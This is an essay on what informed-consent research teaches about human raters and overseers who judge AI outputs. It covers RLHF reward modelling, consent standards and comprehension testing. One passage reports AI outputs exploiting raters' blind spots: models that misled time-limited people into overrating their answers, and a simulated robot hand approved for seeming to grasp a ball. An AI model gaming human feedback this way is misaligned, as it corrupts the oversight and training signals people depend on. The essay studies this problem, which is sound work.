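# What research on informed consent teaches about human raters who judge AI outputs they may not understand

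## Informed consent and the human ratings that train AI

Informed consent means that a person freely agrees to a medical treatment or research study after being told what it involves and understanding it. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often people consent without understanding, and testing ways to help them understand. Similarly, developers train language models partly on the judgments of people who pick the better of two outputs but may not understand what they are comparing. No published experiment appears to have tested methods from consent research on these raters, so the case for applying them rests on how similar the two situations are.

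### The parts of informed consent

Over the twentieth century, informed consent replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. In practice, it gives patients a veto, so a patient with no medical training can stop an operation that every physician on the ward recommends.

The usual division into parts comes from the Belmont Report, a statement of research ethics that a US national commission issued in 1979 and that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named three elements:

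- Information (or disclosure) is what the investigator tells the person: the procedures and their purpose, the risks and expected benefits, any alternative treatments, and the freedom to ask questions and to withdraw.
- Comprehension is the person's grasp of all this. The commission made investigators responsible for finding out whether the person had understood, held that the duty grows with the risk, and thought an oral or written test suitable on occasion.
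- Voluntariness means agreement without coercion, which is a threat of harm, and without undue influence, such as an excessive reward.

Comprehension needs to be listed separately from disclosure because people can be told something without understanding it. For example, they can read a plain-language explanation of a placebo-controlled trial and still not realize that they themselves might get the placebo. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies for *The reality of informed consent*. In most of them, few trial participants could correctly answer questions about what they had agreed to.

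A signed consent form does not show that a patient was properly informed. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes who faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interest. The shoulders did stick, and the baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen. The court held that the doctor had a duty to tell her, and that a doctor does not meet this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" she cannot follow, let alone by routinely collecting her signature.

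Regulators agree. In its guidance *Informed Consent* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration says it is a mistake to equate consent with a signed form, and repeats its earlier statement that the form is evidence only that someone provided the required information. Isles (2013), in *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, cites a survey in which one in seven trial participants reported that nobody from the research team had gone through the form with them, though their forms presumably looked the same as everyone else's.

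### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The main method for training on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it for goals that are hard to specify in advance, such as giving answers people find clear and helpful. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. Developers train a language model until it can follow users' requests.
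2. The model writes two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that output.
4. The language model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The reward model now stands in for the rater.

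RLHF is now, as Lambert describes it, one part of a larger set of techniques that includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Lambert sees preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. When raters judge only style, the right answer is whichever output they like, so there is little to misunderstand. Misunderstanding becomes a problem when a choice that looks like a matter of taste also depends on whether the code runs or the cited case exists.

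A standard way to connect choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and the probability that a rater will pick A depends only on the difference between them. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

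Training works backwards from choices to scores. *HPS* (2025) defines the penalty for each recorded choice as the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the output the rater picked. In the example, the reward model's penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all the choices as small as it can.

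Each record in that total consists of a prompt, two outputs and the winner, with no field for what the rater understood. Suppose 100 raters see the pair above and 73 pick A. Perhaps all 100 understood both outputs and 73 preferred A. Or perhaps 27 raters chose B because they caught a mistake in A, and the other 73 missed it and chose A because it was more fluent. The counts are the same in both cases, so the reward model ends up with the same one-point gap in A's favour. Guessing is just as hard to detect, because raters who choose at random split about evenly, and the formula treats an even split as meaning the outputs are equally good.

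Adding a tie option does not solve this by itself. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to let raters declare a tie, and its experiments show benefits from counting ties. But a tie is still a judgment about the outputs, and raters who can follow neither output may well choose the same option as raters who find them equally good.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the problem into symbols. They assume that a person judges an AI's behaviour by its features, meaning high-level properties such as correctness. Write R for how much the person values a feature, λ for how far the feature is really present, and ε for how far the person believes it is present. Then, adding up over all the features:

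true value = Σ λ × R

feedback given = Σ ε × R

The developer receives only the second sum. A rater with sound values (R) and a false belief (ε) therefore gives bad feedback in good faith. Seeing everything does not prevent this. In Lang and Forré's example, a person may have every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

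They propose working out what the rater believed, then crediting the feedback to the behaviour the rater thought they saw. They concede that nobody can model such beliefs precisely, and suggest adapting large AI models to approximate them. Consent researchers use the cruder method of asking people questions about the material and marking their answers. This would recover only a small part of ε, but it would provide a measurement, which the standard preference record currently lacks.

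### Raters and overseers

The comparison with informed consent fits raters and overseers differently. Raters judge AI outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model, while overseers approve, stop or correct what an AI system does in use. An engineer who clicks "allow" before a coding agent deletes a set of files is acting as an overseer, and might spend the afternoon as a rater, comparing pairs of answers.

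A rater's wrong choice is one of many, so better-informed raters may outvote it. But if most raters share the misunderstanding, the reward model learns it and applies it to outputs that no person will ever check. An overseer's wrong approval, by contrast, takes effect at once on one action, with no other judgments to offset it.

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divide informed consent into seven elements, which are listed in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Informed Consent*. They separate *deciding* in favour of a plan from *authorizing* it. An overseer is more like a patient than a rater is, because patients and overseers do both. A rater only decides, because no action goes ahead on the strength of one rating.

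### Where the comparison holds

In both settings, a non-expert judges technical material from a better-informed source. A patient cannot check the surgeon's account of the risks, and a rater who does not know the programming language has to rely on an explanation from the same model that wrote the code. The comparison is weaker when the rater is an expert in the subject, but even experts are laypeople in most other subjects.

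Time is often short, too. The Belmont Report warns that a rapid or disorganized presentation, or too little time to think, can damage a person's ability to choose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges considered the objection that a normal consultation is too short to discuss risks. They answered that a legal duty is needed to make hurried doctors stop and have the discussion. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which AI models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' answers and programs.

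Raters are in a similar situation to patients, so it is reasonable to expect that they too will sometimes approve what they have not understood, and that asking them whether they understood will not be enough to find out. The similarity is no reason to expect that raters do this as often as patients.

### Where it breaks down

Informed consent protects the person who gives it, whereas a rating mostly affects the model's eventual users, who never meet the rater. A patient may tell her doctor that she would rather not hear about the risks, and the court in *Montgomery* accepted that she is entitled to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that consent is valid without comprehension as long as the person had a fair opportunity to understand. Both positions make sense because the decision is the patient's to make, even badly. But a rating is useful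 to the extent that it carries information about the output, and a rater who does not understand the output supplies bad information even after every opportunity to understand it. The requirement for comprehension is therefore, if anything, stricter for raters than for patients, although raters probably have less personal motive to meet it because their own bodies are not at stake.

The second, practical difference is that a consent form has agreed content to test comprehension against, while a rated output may not. FDA regulations list eight basic elements of information that every participant must receive, including the purpose of the research, the foreseeable risks and the right to withdraw, and a review board approves the wording in advance. Anyone testing comprehension can write questions from the form and mark the answers against it. For a rated output, the right answer may be in dispute,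 too expensive to establish, or unknown to everyone involved.

A participant in a drug trial can give informed consent even if nobody yet knows the drug's side effects, as long as the participant understands that they are unknown. But a rater who understands that nobody knows whether a proof is correct still cannot say which of two proofs is better. Tests like those used for informed consent should therefore transfer most easily to the parts of a rater's job that have settled content, such as the rating instructions and items with a gold label, meaning an answer that someone has established independently of the rater.

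The last and perhaps most serious difference is that an AI output may come from a process that adapts to its readers' blind spots through thousands of rounds of trial and error. Consent forms are not produced this way, though consent materials can also lean towards a yes. The FDA warns that calling a study a "therapeutic trial" may lead people to expect a direct benefit, and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician withheld a risk because of the choice it would have prompted. Lambert notes that the reward signal in RLHF is at best a proxy for the real goal, and that training can over-optimize it. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré recount, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was merely in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and approved, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

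Much of the misunderstanding of consent forms comes from their length and technical language, and a better form can remove some of it. Training a model on human ratings penalizes the mistakes raters catch, so the mistakes that remain may be the ones raters tend to miss. Methods that helped patients understand a fixed document could therefore help raters less.

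## Deciding what a rater has to understand

We have to decide what raters need to understand about an output before we can test whether they understand it. Consent researchers have not settled the same problem, partly because a strict standard would exclude many people who now take part in research.

### How much comprehension valid consent requires

*Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) describes what it calls the standard view, that consent is valid only if participants understand everything relevant to their decision that researchers have a duty to tell them. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items of information to give participants in every study. Few participants understand that much. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of US cancer patients in clinical trials in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under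 study had been proven the best for their cancer, and 40% were unsure.

Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, found that even experts have trouble sticking to a standard they set themselves. The study concerned biobanks, which store donated samples and health data for later research. Over three rounds of questions, at least 70% of a multidisciplinary panel agreed on a short list of points donors must understand for their consent to be valid. The researchers turned the list into a quiz for a national online survey. People who missed a question reread that part of the consent form and answered another question on the same topic. Even with this second chance, about a third of the whole sample, weighted to represent English-speaking US adults, did not get a perfect score.

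The researchers then showed the panel how many people had failed each item and asked what should happen to them. For some items the panel had called essential, more than 30% of the experts now said people who failed should be allowed to enrol. In follow-up interviews with about half the panel, more than three-quarters still supported a minimum standard, but about half would have enrolled people who did not meet it. "We all kinda backed down," one panelist said. Nearly all kept their positions when the interviewer asked about a riskier cancer drug trial. Beskow and Weinfurt suggested that it might be better to treat comprehension as an aspiration than as a requirement.

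The *American Journal of Bioethics* published 13 replies alongside the article, and they disagreed sharply. *Informed Consent Requires Understanding* (Pope, 2019) argued that even complete disclosure is not enough. The editors, Wieten, Blythe and Magnus, favored treating understanding as an aspiration in *Informed Consent: A Matter of Aspiration Since 1966 (At Least)*. They thought part of the value of consent lies in treating participants as people worth explaining things to, even when the explanation fails.

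The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan had argued against the standard view years earlier, in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007). So many participants misunderstand that enforcing the standard would stop a great deal of valuable research, so he argues that it needs a very good justification. The obvious one is that understanding lets people protect their own interests. But if an independent committee has approved a trial whose expected benefits to the participants themselves outweigh the risks, their interests are already protected, and their ignorance does them no harm. He concludes that consent without understanding can be "perfectly valid" in such a trial.

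Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Research usually adds scans, blood draws or biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. The argument also can't be extended to all low-risk trials, because it depends on the participant's interests already being safe.

Millum and Bromwich probably make the strongest argument for a low standard of understanding. Consent waives a right, such as the right not to have someone put a needle in your arm. To waive it, they argue, you need to understand only three things: that you are being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what you are consenting to. Researchers must still disclose the risks, but for a different reason, which two cases illustrate.

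In the first case, a researcher tells a participant about two risks of a drug and adds that there may be unknown ones. A third risk exists, but nobody knows about it. The participant's consent seems valid. In the second case, the researcher knows about the third risk and hides it, and the consent seems invalid. The participant understands the same things in both cases, so Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent fails in the second case because the researcher controlled the decision by hiding the risk, not because of a gap in the participant's understanding.

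The best argument for a demanding standard comes from a case where nobody hides anything. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, imagines a refugee trapped in a shelled building. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis; wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the building collapses first and kills the refugee; or prop up the building, which will crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, so the medic mimes pulling the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

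The medic has done everything possible to explain, and the refugee knows roughly what the medic is proposing. Dougherty argues that the refugee's thumbs-up is still not valid consent, because the refugee knows nothing about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead, as if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty concludes more generally that your choice cannot justify what others do to you if they know you made it from too poor a position, however hard they tried to improve that position.

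### When the decision affects other people

Most of these arguments assume that the person who decides also bears the consequences. That isn't true of raters, which most weakens the case for a low standard of understanding.

Understanding Millum and Bromwich's three items is enough for a person to waive their own right, but a rater can't waive anything on behalf of the people who will later rely on the model's answers. One of Beskow and Weinfurt's panelists said that people who would rather think about lunch during the explanation should be left to decide in their own way. This appeal to autonomy fails for raters because their inattention can harm other people.

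Sreenivasan's argument applies to raters only in a narrow form: a rater's ignorance matters less if someone else reliably checks every answer before it can do harm. But a safe trial still needs consent, whereas a rating of correctness adds little once a reliable check has settled the matter. His point about the harm of turning people away is also weaker for raters, because a patient who is turned away may lose a treatment, while a company can usually send an item to a different rater. Turning raters away becomes a serious problem again when nobody available can meet the standard.

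Other considerations carry over well:

- Dougherty's principle concerns the position of the person deciding, and not the effort that others put into explaining. Likewise, excellent instructions do not make a rating informative if the rater still cannot follow the output.
- Millum and Bromwich accept that researchers have duties beyond obtaining valid consent. One is a duty of care, which gives them more reason to check understanding when more is at stake. Another is to keep their own expertise up to date, partly for the sake of good science. Both duties concern how things turn out, so they still make sense when the outcome falls on strangers.
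- One panelist worried that participants who misunderstand a study will spread the misunderstanding in their communities. This was a minor theme in the biobank interviews, but for ratings it is the main concern, because training can spread one group's mistake to every user of a model.

Refusal also works differently for raters and overseers. Sreenivasan suggested treating an ignorant decision to join a favourable trial the same way as an ignorant decision to stay out. Bromwich answers that a person who refuses in ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated their rights. Dougherty also thinks that refusing takes less understanding than consenting. Overseers should therefore usually be free to stop an action simply because they do not understand it, but should need to understand more before approving it. The exception is when delay is dangerous, as in the collapsing building. Raters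 comparing two answers have no such safe default, because rejecting one means choosing the other.

Beskow and Weinfurt advise research teams to find out how many people would meet a standard before they adopt it. This advice is risky for raters, because a team might respond to a low pass rate by dropping facts that still matter to whether an answer is correct. It is safer to decide what raters must understand before checking how many of them do. A low pass rate is then a good reason to train people, hire specialists or collect fewer ratings.

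### Knowing a fact and seeing that it applies

People can know a fact without applying it to their own case, so a list of facts is an incomplete standard for understanding. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues saw this in the early 1980s when they interviewed patients who had joined psychiatric trials. *Therapeutic Misconception*, in Psychiatric News, reports Appelbaum's account of one of these patients, a 25-year-old college graduate in a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder.

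Without prompting, she accurately described the study's three groups and said that assignment was random and that neither patients nor doctors would know who got what. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she said she had no idea, hoped it wasn't by chance, and suggested that each person would probably get the medication they needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly answered, "By lottery, by chance." She then wondered aloud whether this study used such a procedure and decided that it did not.

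Appelbaum's group named this kind of mistake the *therapeutic misconception*, the belief that a trial's procedures are meant to treat the individual participant, when their purpose is to produce valid results. In their 1987 survey of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60% did not know that assignment was random, and 40% expected the researchers to assign treatments according to clinical need. Some of these people had missed the information. But *False hopes and best data* (Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues, 1987) reports that even people who showed that they understood randomization and placebos often still believed they would get whichever treatment was best for them. They expected a trial to work like ordinary medical care, in which the doctor picks a treatment for the patient.

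Similar results have come from very different groups. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* describes adolescents who considered a hypothetical trial of HIV-prevention drugs. Most seemed to grasp what random assignment would mean for them, but over half assumed that the investigator would give them whatever was best for their health. The study description had compared assignment to a coin toss but not explained how research differs from treatment. *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?* covers a trial in Burkina Faso, where only 41 of 162 respondents remembered that different children received different medicines. Even among those 41, people thought the choice had depended on each child's constitution or illness.

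Consent researchers therefore distinguish *understanding* a fact from *appreciating* it, which means recognizing that it applies to oneself. The MacCAT-T, a widely used interview for assessing patients' capacity to consent, scores the two separately. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* explains that patients show understanding by paraphrasing what they have heard, and appreciation by acknowledging that it applies to them.

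Appreciation is easy to misjudge, though. Relias Media, in *Therapeutic misconception not well understood*, describes a trial with sham surgery in which 83% of respondents correctly said that participants had a 50% chance of landing in either group. Asked about their own chances, only 55% gave the right number. The rest answered with comments rather than wrong numbers. One typical comment expressed disappointment at not getting "the real thing", which a person can say while knowing the odds.

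A rater would make the equivalent mistake by saying, when asked, that a fluent answer can be wrong, but still trusting the fluent answer on the screen. Another rater might know that the instructions put accuracy above length, yet take a longer answer's extra detail as a sign of accuracy. The consent studies show that asking people to repeat the instructions would not reveal such mistakes, though they do not show how common the mistakes are among raters.

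### Two standards for overseers

*Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for people who oversee AI systems, called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that a person needs to oversee an AI's work on it meaningfully. People below the threshold can still click "approve", but they cannot catch a problem or recover from one.

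Lin and colleagues put the threshold into practice along three dimensions: the person's capacity to verify outputs, interaction design that keeps people thinking, and institutional support such as time for checking. Only verification is something a person can understand or fail to understand, so the more useful list for setting a comprehension standard is their breakdown of what the overseer must be able to do:

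- *Verification* is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, even when it reads well.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result without the AI's help when something goes wrong.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to notice missing evidence or dangerous uncertainty, and to stop or ask for help.

They hold that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another, but they ask for much less than the ability to do the whole job by hand. A doctor has to be able to list the plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognize when to escalate, but does not have to be able to diagnose every patient without AI. Suggested checks include giving doctors patient charts with planted errors and no AI to help.

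In this position paper, Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they don't test this experimentally or give a score that marks the threshold. They are also mainly concerned with experts who lose understanding by relying on AI, while many raters may never have had that understanding. The three abilities are still a helpful starting point for raters, particularly boundary awareness, which a standard built only from facts would leave out.

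The legal standard is less specific. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. It requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that intervention in general requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.

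Article 14 is thus closer to a duty of disclosure than to a test of comprehension. It requires providers to make understanding possible, and a separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to choose competent, trained overseers, but neither specifies how to check whether an overseer has understood. Article 14 also doesn't cover raters who compare answers for training. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, so organizations should check which date applies to their kind of system.

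### A worked example: two answers about a drug interaction

In a made-up case, a user writes, "I take drug X every day for my heart. Can I take drug Y for my back pain for the next two weeks?" Pharmacists have established that Y slows the body's removal of X. A single dose of Y makes little difference, but after several days of both drugs, X builds up to a harmful level.

The first answer is warm and detailed. It tells the user to go ahead because the two drugs act on different parts of the body, and recommends taking Y with food. The second is short and rather blunt. It warns that Y can raise the level of X and tells the user not to combine them without asking a doctor or pharmacist. The instructions rank safety and accuracy above style, so the second answer is better.

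One workable rule is to call an item essential if a rater who misunderstood it could easily choose the wrong answer. The rule borrows the consent panel's idea of a short list of essentials, but selects items by whether misunderstanding them would change the rating rather than by whether valid consent requires them.

| Part of the task | What there is to grasp | Essential? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
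| Instructions | Safety and accuracy come before style | Yes | Otherwise the warmer answer may win |
| Instructions | The detailed rules on tone and formatting | No | They cannot outweigh a safety error |
| Question | The user takes X daily and wants Y for two weeks | Yes | A single dose would be a different case |
| Question | The name of the user's heart condition | No | The interaction is the same in this example |
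| First answer | It tells the user to combine the drugs | Yes | This is the dangerous advice |
| First answer | Why "different parts of the body" is a bad argument | No | The established facts settle the matter |
| Second answer | It tells the user to ask before combining them | Yes | This is the safe advice |
| Deciding facts | Taking Y for several days makes X build up to a harmful level | Yes | It determines which answer is right |
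| Deciding facts | The chemistry of how Y slows the removal of X | No | The effect matters here, not the mechanism |
| Deciding facts | The danger applies to this user's two-week plan | Yes | Knowing the general fact is not enough |
| Use of the rating | It may train a model whose later answers nobody checks | Yes | A rater who expects a pharmacist to check may favour style |
| Use of the rating | How the reward model calculates its scores | No | It does not change which answer is better |

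Raters can look up the deciding facts if they don't already know them, as long as they use a source other than the two answers and can read it properly. Reading it properly requires appreciation, which here means seeing whether a fact applies to the user's situation. A rater might read on a reference page that one dose of Y is safe with X and approve the first answer, without seeing that this fact does not cover a user who plans to take Y for two weeks.

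The minimal consent standard would also require very little of a rater. Applied to rating, Millum and Bromwich's three items would be knowing that you are giving a rating, how to record it, and which two answers you are comparing. A rater in the example could know all three and still recommend a dangerous combination.

A rater with the three abilities that Lin and colleagues describe would catch more. With good verification skills, the rater would notice that two drugs can act on different parts of the body and still affect each other's levels. That would weaken the first answer's argument but would not show that these two drugs are dangerous together, so the rater would still need the facts. Reconstruction is the ability to explain, without either answer on the screen, why two weeks of Y is riskier than one dose. A rater who could not find a reliable source would need boundary awareness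 to admit that they cannot judge the pair. An overseer approving the first answer for a real patient would need the same essentials and the power to withhold it.

The list of what a rater has to understand depends on the two answers being compared. If both warned against combining the drugs but explained the chemistry differently, the rater would need to understand the mechanism. If both were correct and differed only in tone, the rater would need to know the detailed style rules but not the pharmacology. A company cannot write a new list for each of a million comparisons, but it could write one for each type of task and write individual lists only for questions where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

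A rater can choose the right answer without grasping the essentials. Someone who always prefers the more cautious answer would choose correctly here without knowing anything about either drug. The same habit would produce the wrong rating on the next item if the cautious answer warned a patient against a harmless and much-needed medicine.

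## Testing whether someone understands

Since a rater can pick the better answer out of habit, a correct rating is weak evidence of understanding. A signature on a consent form is weak evidence too, so since around 1980 consent researchers have asked people questions about what they agreed to. The scores are often low, and they depend heavily on how and when researchers ask, which matters to anyone writing a similar test for raters.

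### What trial participants understood

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined the results of 103 studies published up to October 2013. Some studies covered more than one group, so the analysis had 135 groups. Most were adult patients in real clinical trials, and most of the others were parents deciding for a child.

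| What people had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
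| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment is available if they withdraw | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The study compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success is uncertain (no therapeutic misconception) | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

About three-quarters of people knew they were in a study and could leave it, but only about half understood randomization or placebos. One likely reason is that most people have quit something voluntary before, whereas patients don't expect a doctor to choose their treatment by lottery.

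Tam and colleagues counted people as having the therapeutic misconception if they did not realize that success was uncertain, but Appelbaum's group described a different mistake. The 38% whom Tam and colleagues counted might still have known that a computer would pick their treatment, and some of the other 62% might not have.

Rates by topic also don't show how many people understood everything they needed to. If 52% of a group understand randomization and 53% understand placebos, the share who understand both could be anything from 5% to 52%. When raters have to grasp several essentials at once, each rater therefore needs an individual score, because the average on each question could be good even if few raters got all of them right.

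Tam and colleagues expected understanding to have improved over 30 years of guidelines and better research methods, but it had not changed on any topic. They suggest that people may have reached the limit of what they can understand, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

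A more recent analysis has been retracted. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 117 studies and put understanding of randomization at 39.4% and of placebos at 4.8%. PLOS One withdrew it in June 2025. The journal's *Retraction* (2025) says the article was one of a series of submissions that raised concerns about manipulation of the publication process, and that these concerns call the "validity and provenance" of the results into question. The editors did not name a specific error. The placebo figure was already odd, because the lowest result for placebos in the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed was 13%. Tam and colleagues' estimates are therefore the better guide, though they are more than ten years old.

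### Why the studies disagree

The averages combine very different results. In the review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, the share of people who understood randomization ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in another. Tam and colleagues acknowledge that some methodologists would not average results that vary this much, but they did so partly to find out what the variation depended on.

Understanding depended partly on the participants. Those with less education were less likely to understand placebos, randomization or the right to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the benefits or to be able to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse or leave. Tam and colleagues wonder whether some did not dare to, for fear of displeasing their doctor. If so, the researchers may have marked realistic answers as wrong.

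Understanding also varied with the kind of trial. Participants in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose, were less likely than participants in other trials to know the study's purpose, but more likely to know its risks. A person or group can thus be well informed about one topic and badly informed about another, so a rater's good score on one type of task is weak evidence that they understand a different type.

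The rest of the variation came from the tests themselves, starting with their timing. The studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested people anywhere from before they consented to five years afterwards. Tam and colleagues found that people who took the test later were less likely to name a risk or to understand confidentiality. A late test partly measures memory, so someone who fails it may have understood when they consented.

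Memory matters less for raters, because the output is on the screen while they judge it. The closest equivalent in consent research is an Italian study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, in which people could look up the answers in the consent form. The share who answered correctly about the benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they had found the right passage, so having the text available is evidently not enough to ensure a correct answer. People can also pass an open-book test of facts by copying out a sentence they don't understand.

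### Choosing an answer and giving one

People score higher on tests of understanding when they can choose answers from a list. Tam and colleagues found that participants who were asked open-ended questions were less likely to show that they understood the study's purpose, its voluntary nature or their right to withdraw, and less likely to name a risk. The researchers think open-ended questions may measure understanding more accurately, because people have to put what they understand into words.

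According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the difference arises because a multiple-choice question has the right answer on the page, so it tests whether people recognize the answer, not whether they can recall it. The overall results fit this explanation, since 67% of participants understood the risks but only 55% could name one. Different studies tested different topics, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

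Open questions can make people seem to understand less than they do, because people do not always mention what they know, as comments from respondents in the sham-surgery trial showed. It makes sense to ask the open question first and then ask directly about whatever the person left out, since asking the direct questions first would give the answer away.

Neither format settles what score should count as understanding. Applied Clinical Trials covers nine studies of rewritten consent forms and other documents, only one of which had set a minimum score, 70%. In another, readers answered between 61% and 68% of the questions correctly, equivalent to a D at school. The earlier rule for raters avoids an arbitrary percentage by requiring them to get every essential item right, however well they do on the others.

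### Asking people whether they understood

Asking people whether they understood is the easiest test, but not a good one. The best-known evidence comes from the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which US cancer researchers introduced in 2001. It has 20 questions about the facts of a clinical trial and 14 in which people rate their own understanding, so each person gets two scores.

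The QuIC's developers sent it to 287 patients who had recently joined cancer trials at three affiliated US institutions, and 207 replied. Nine in ten were satisfied with the consent process. They gave their own understanding a median rating of 89 out of 100, and their mean score on the factual questions was 78. 63% did not recognize that joining a trial might carry additional risk.

The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between 89 and 78 does not by itself show that patients were overconfident. The correlation between them, 0.25, is more informative. At 0, self-ratings would not help identify who knows more, and at 1, they would rank everyone correctly. The clinicians who had obtained consent also rated each patient's understanding, and their ratings were about as weakly related to the patients' scores. A supervisor's impression that a rater understands the material may be no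 more reliable.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, found a somewhat stronger relationship. They gave 275 adults in Romania a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and eight multiple-choice questions about it. The average score was 6.81 out of 8, and people rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5 on average. The correlation between scores and self-ratings was 0.35, which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Scores were not significantly related to how well people thought they understood medical terms in general.

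People who said they would sign the consent form scored no better than people who said they would not, or that it would depend. If the same is true of raters, approving an output is not evidence that they understood it. The Romanian results are limited, however, because the researchers recruited people through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal email, wrote the questionnaire themselves without formally testing its reliability, and used a made-up procedure that nobody was about to undergo.

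An Argentine study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review found a larger mismatch. Among patients in rheumatology trials, 51% rated their knowledge of the study as high, but only 14% scored high when the researchers tested them.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting from raters, as long as nobody treats them as proof of understanding. It makes sense to believe a rater who says "I can't follow this", since raters have little reason to pretend not to understand, but "I followed it" needs checking. Comparing self-ratings with test scores also shows which raters are confidently wrong, and those raters are the least likely to ask for help.

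### Repeating a fact and using it

Even a good score on an objective test may show only that people can repeat what they have just read. Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, tested 175 people at a Toronto children's hospital (76 patients aged 10 or over and 99 caregivers). Half first watched a video about a research registry for children with one form of arthritis, and the other half first read a consent form with the same information. They then answered 12 true-or-false questions.

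Eleven of the twelve questions were factual, and both groups got about 90% of them right. The twelfth required people to use what they had learned to decide whether they themselves were eligible to join. Only 35% of the video group and 36% of the reading group answered it correctly, compared with the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Guessing can't explain a result that far below chance, so many people must have made the same mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest that questions requiring an inference may be harder, or that neither the video nor the form explained eligibility well. Another possibility is that some people had the wrong study in mind. Most participants were not eligible for the registry, but a researcher had just approached them in a clinic and invited them into a study comparing two ways of explaining the registry. Since they were already in a study, they could naturally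 have concluded that they were eligible for "the study."

We can't tell from a single question which of these explanations is right, or whether people are generally worse at inference than at facts. But the pattern resembles that of Appelbaum's patient, who could define "random" and still believed that her own medication would suit her needs. What a test leaves out can also change its result. If Chan and colleagues had asked only the first 11 questions, they would have had good reason to think that participants understood the registry.

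### How good the existing tests are

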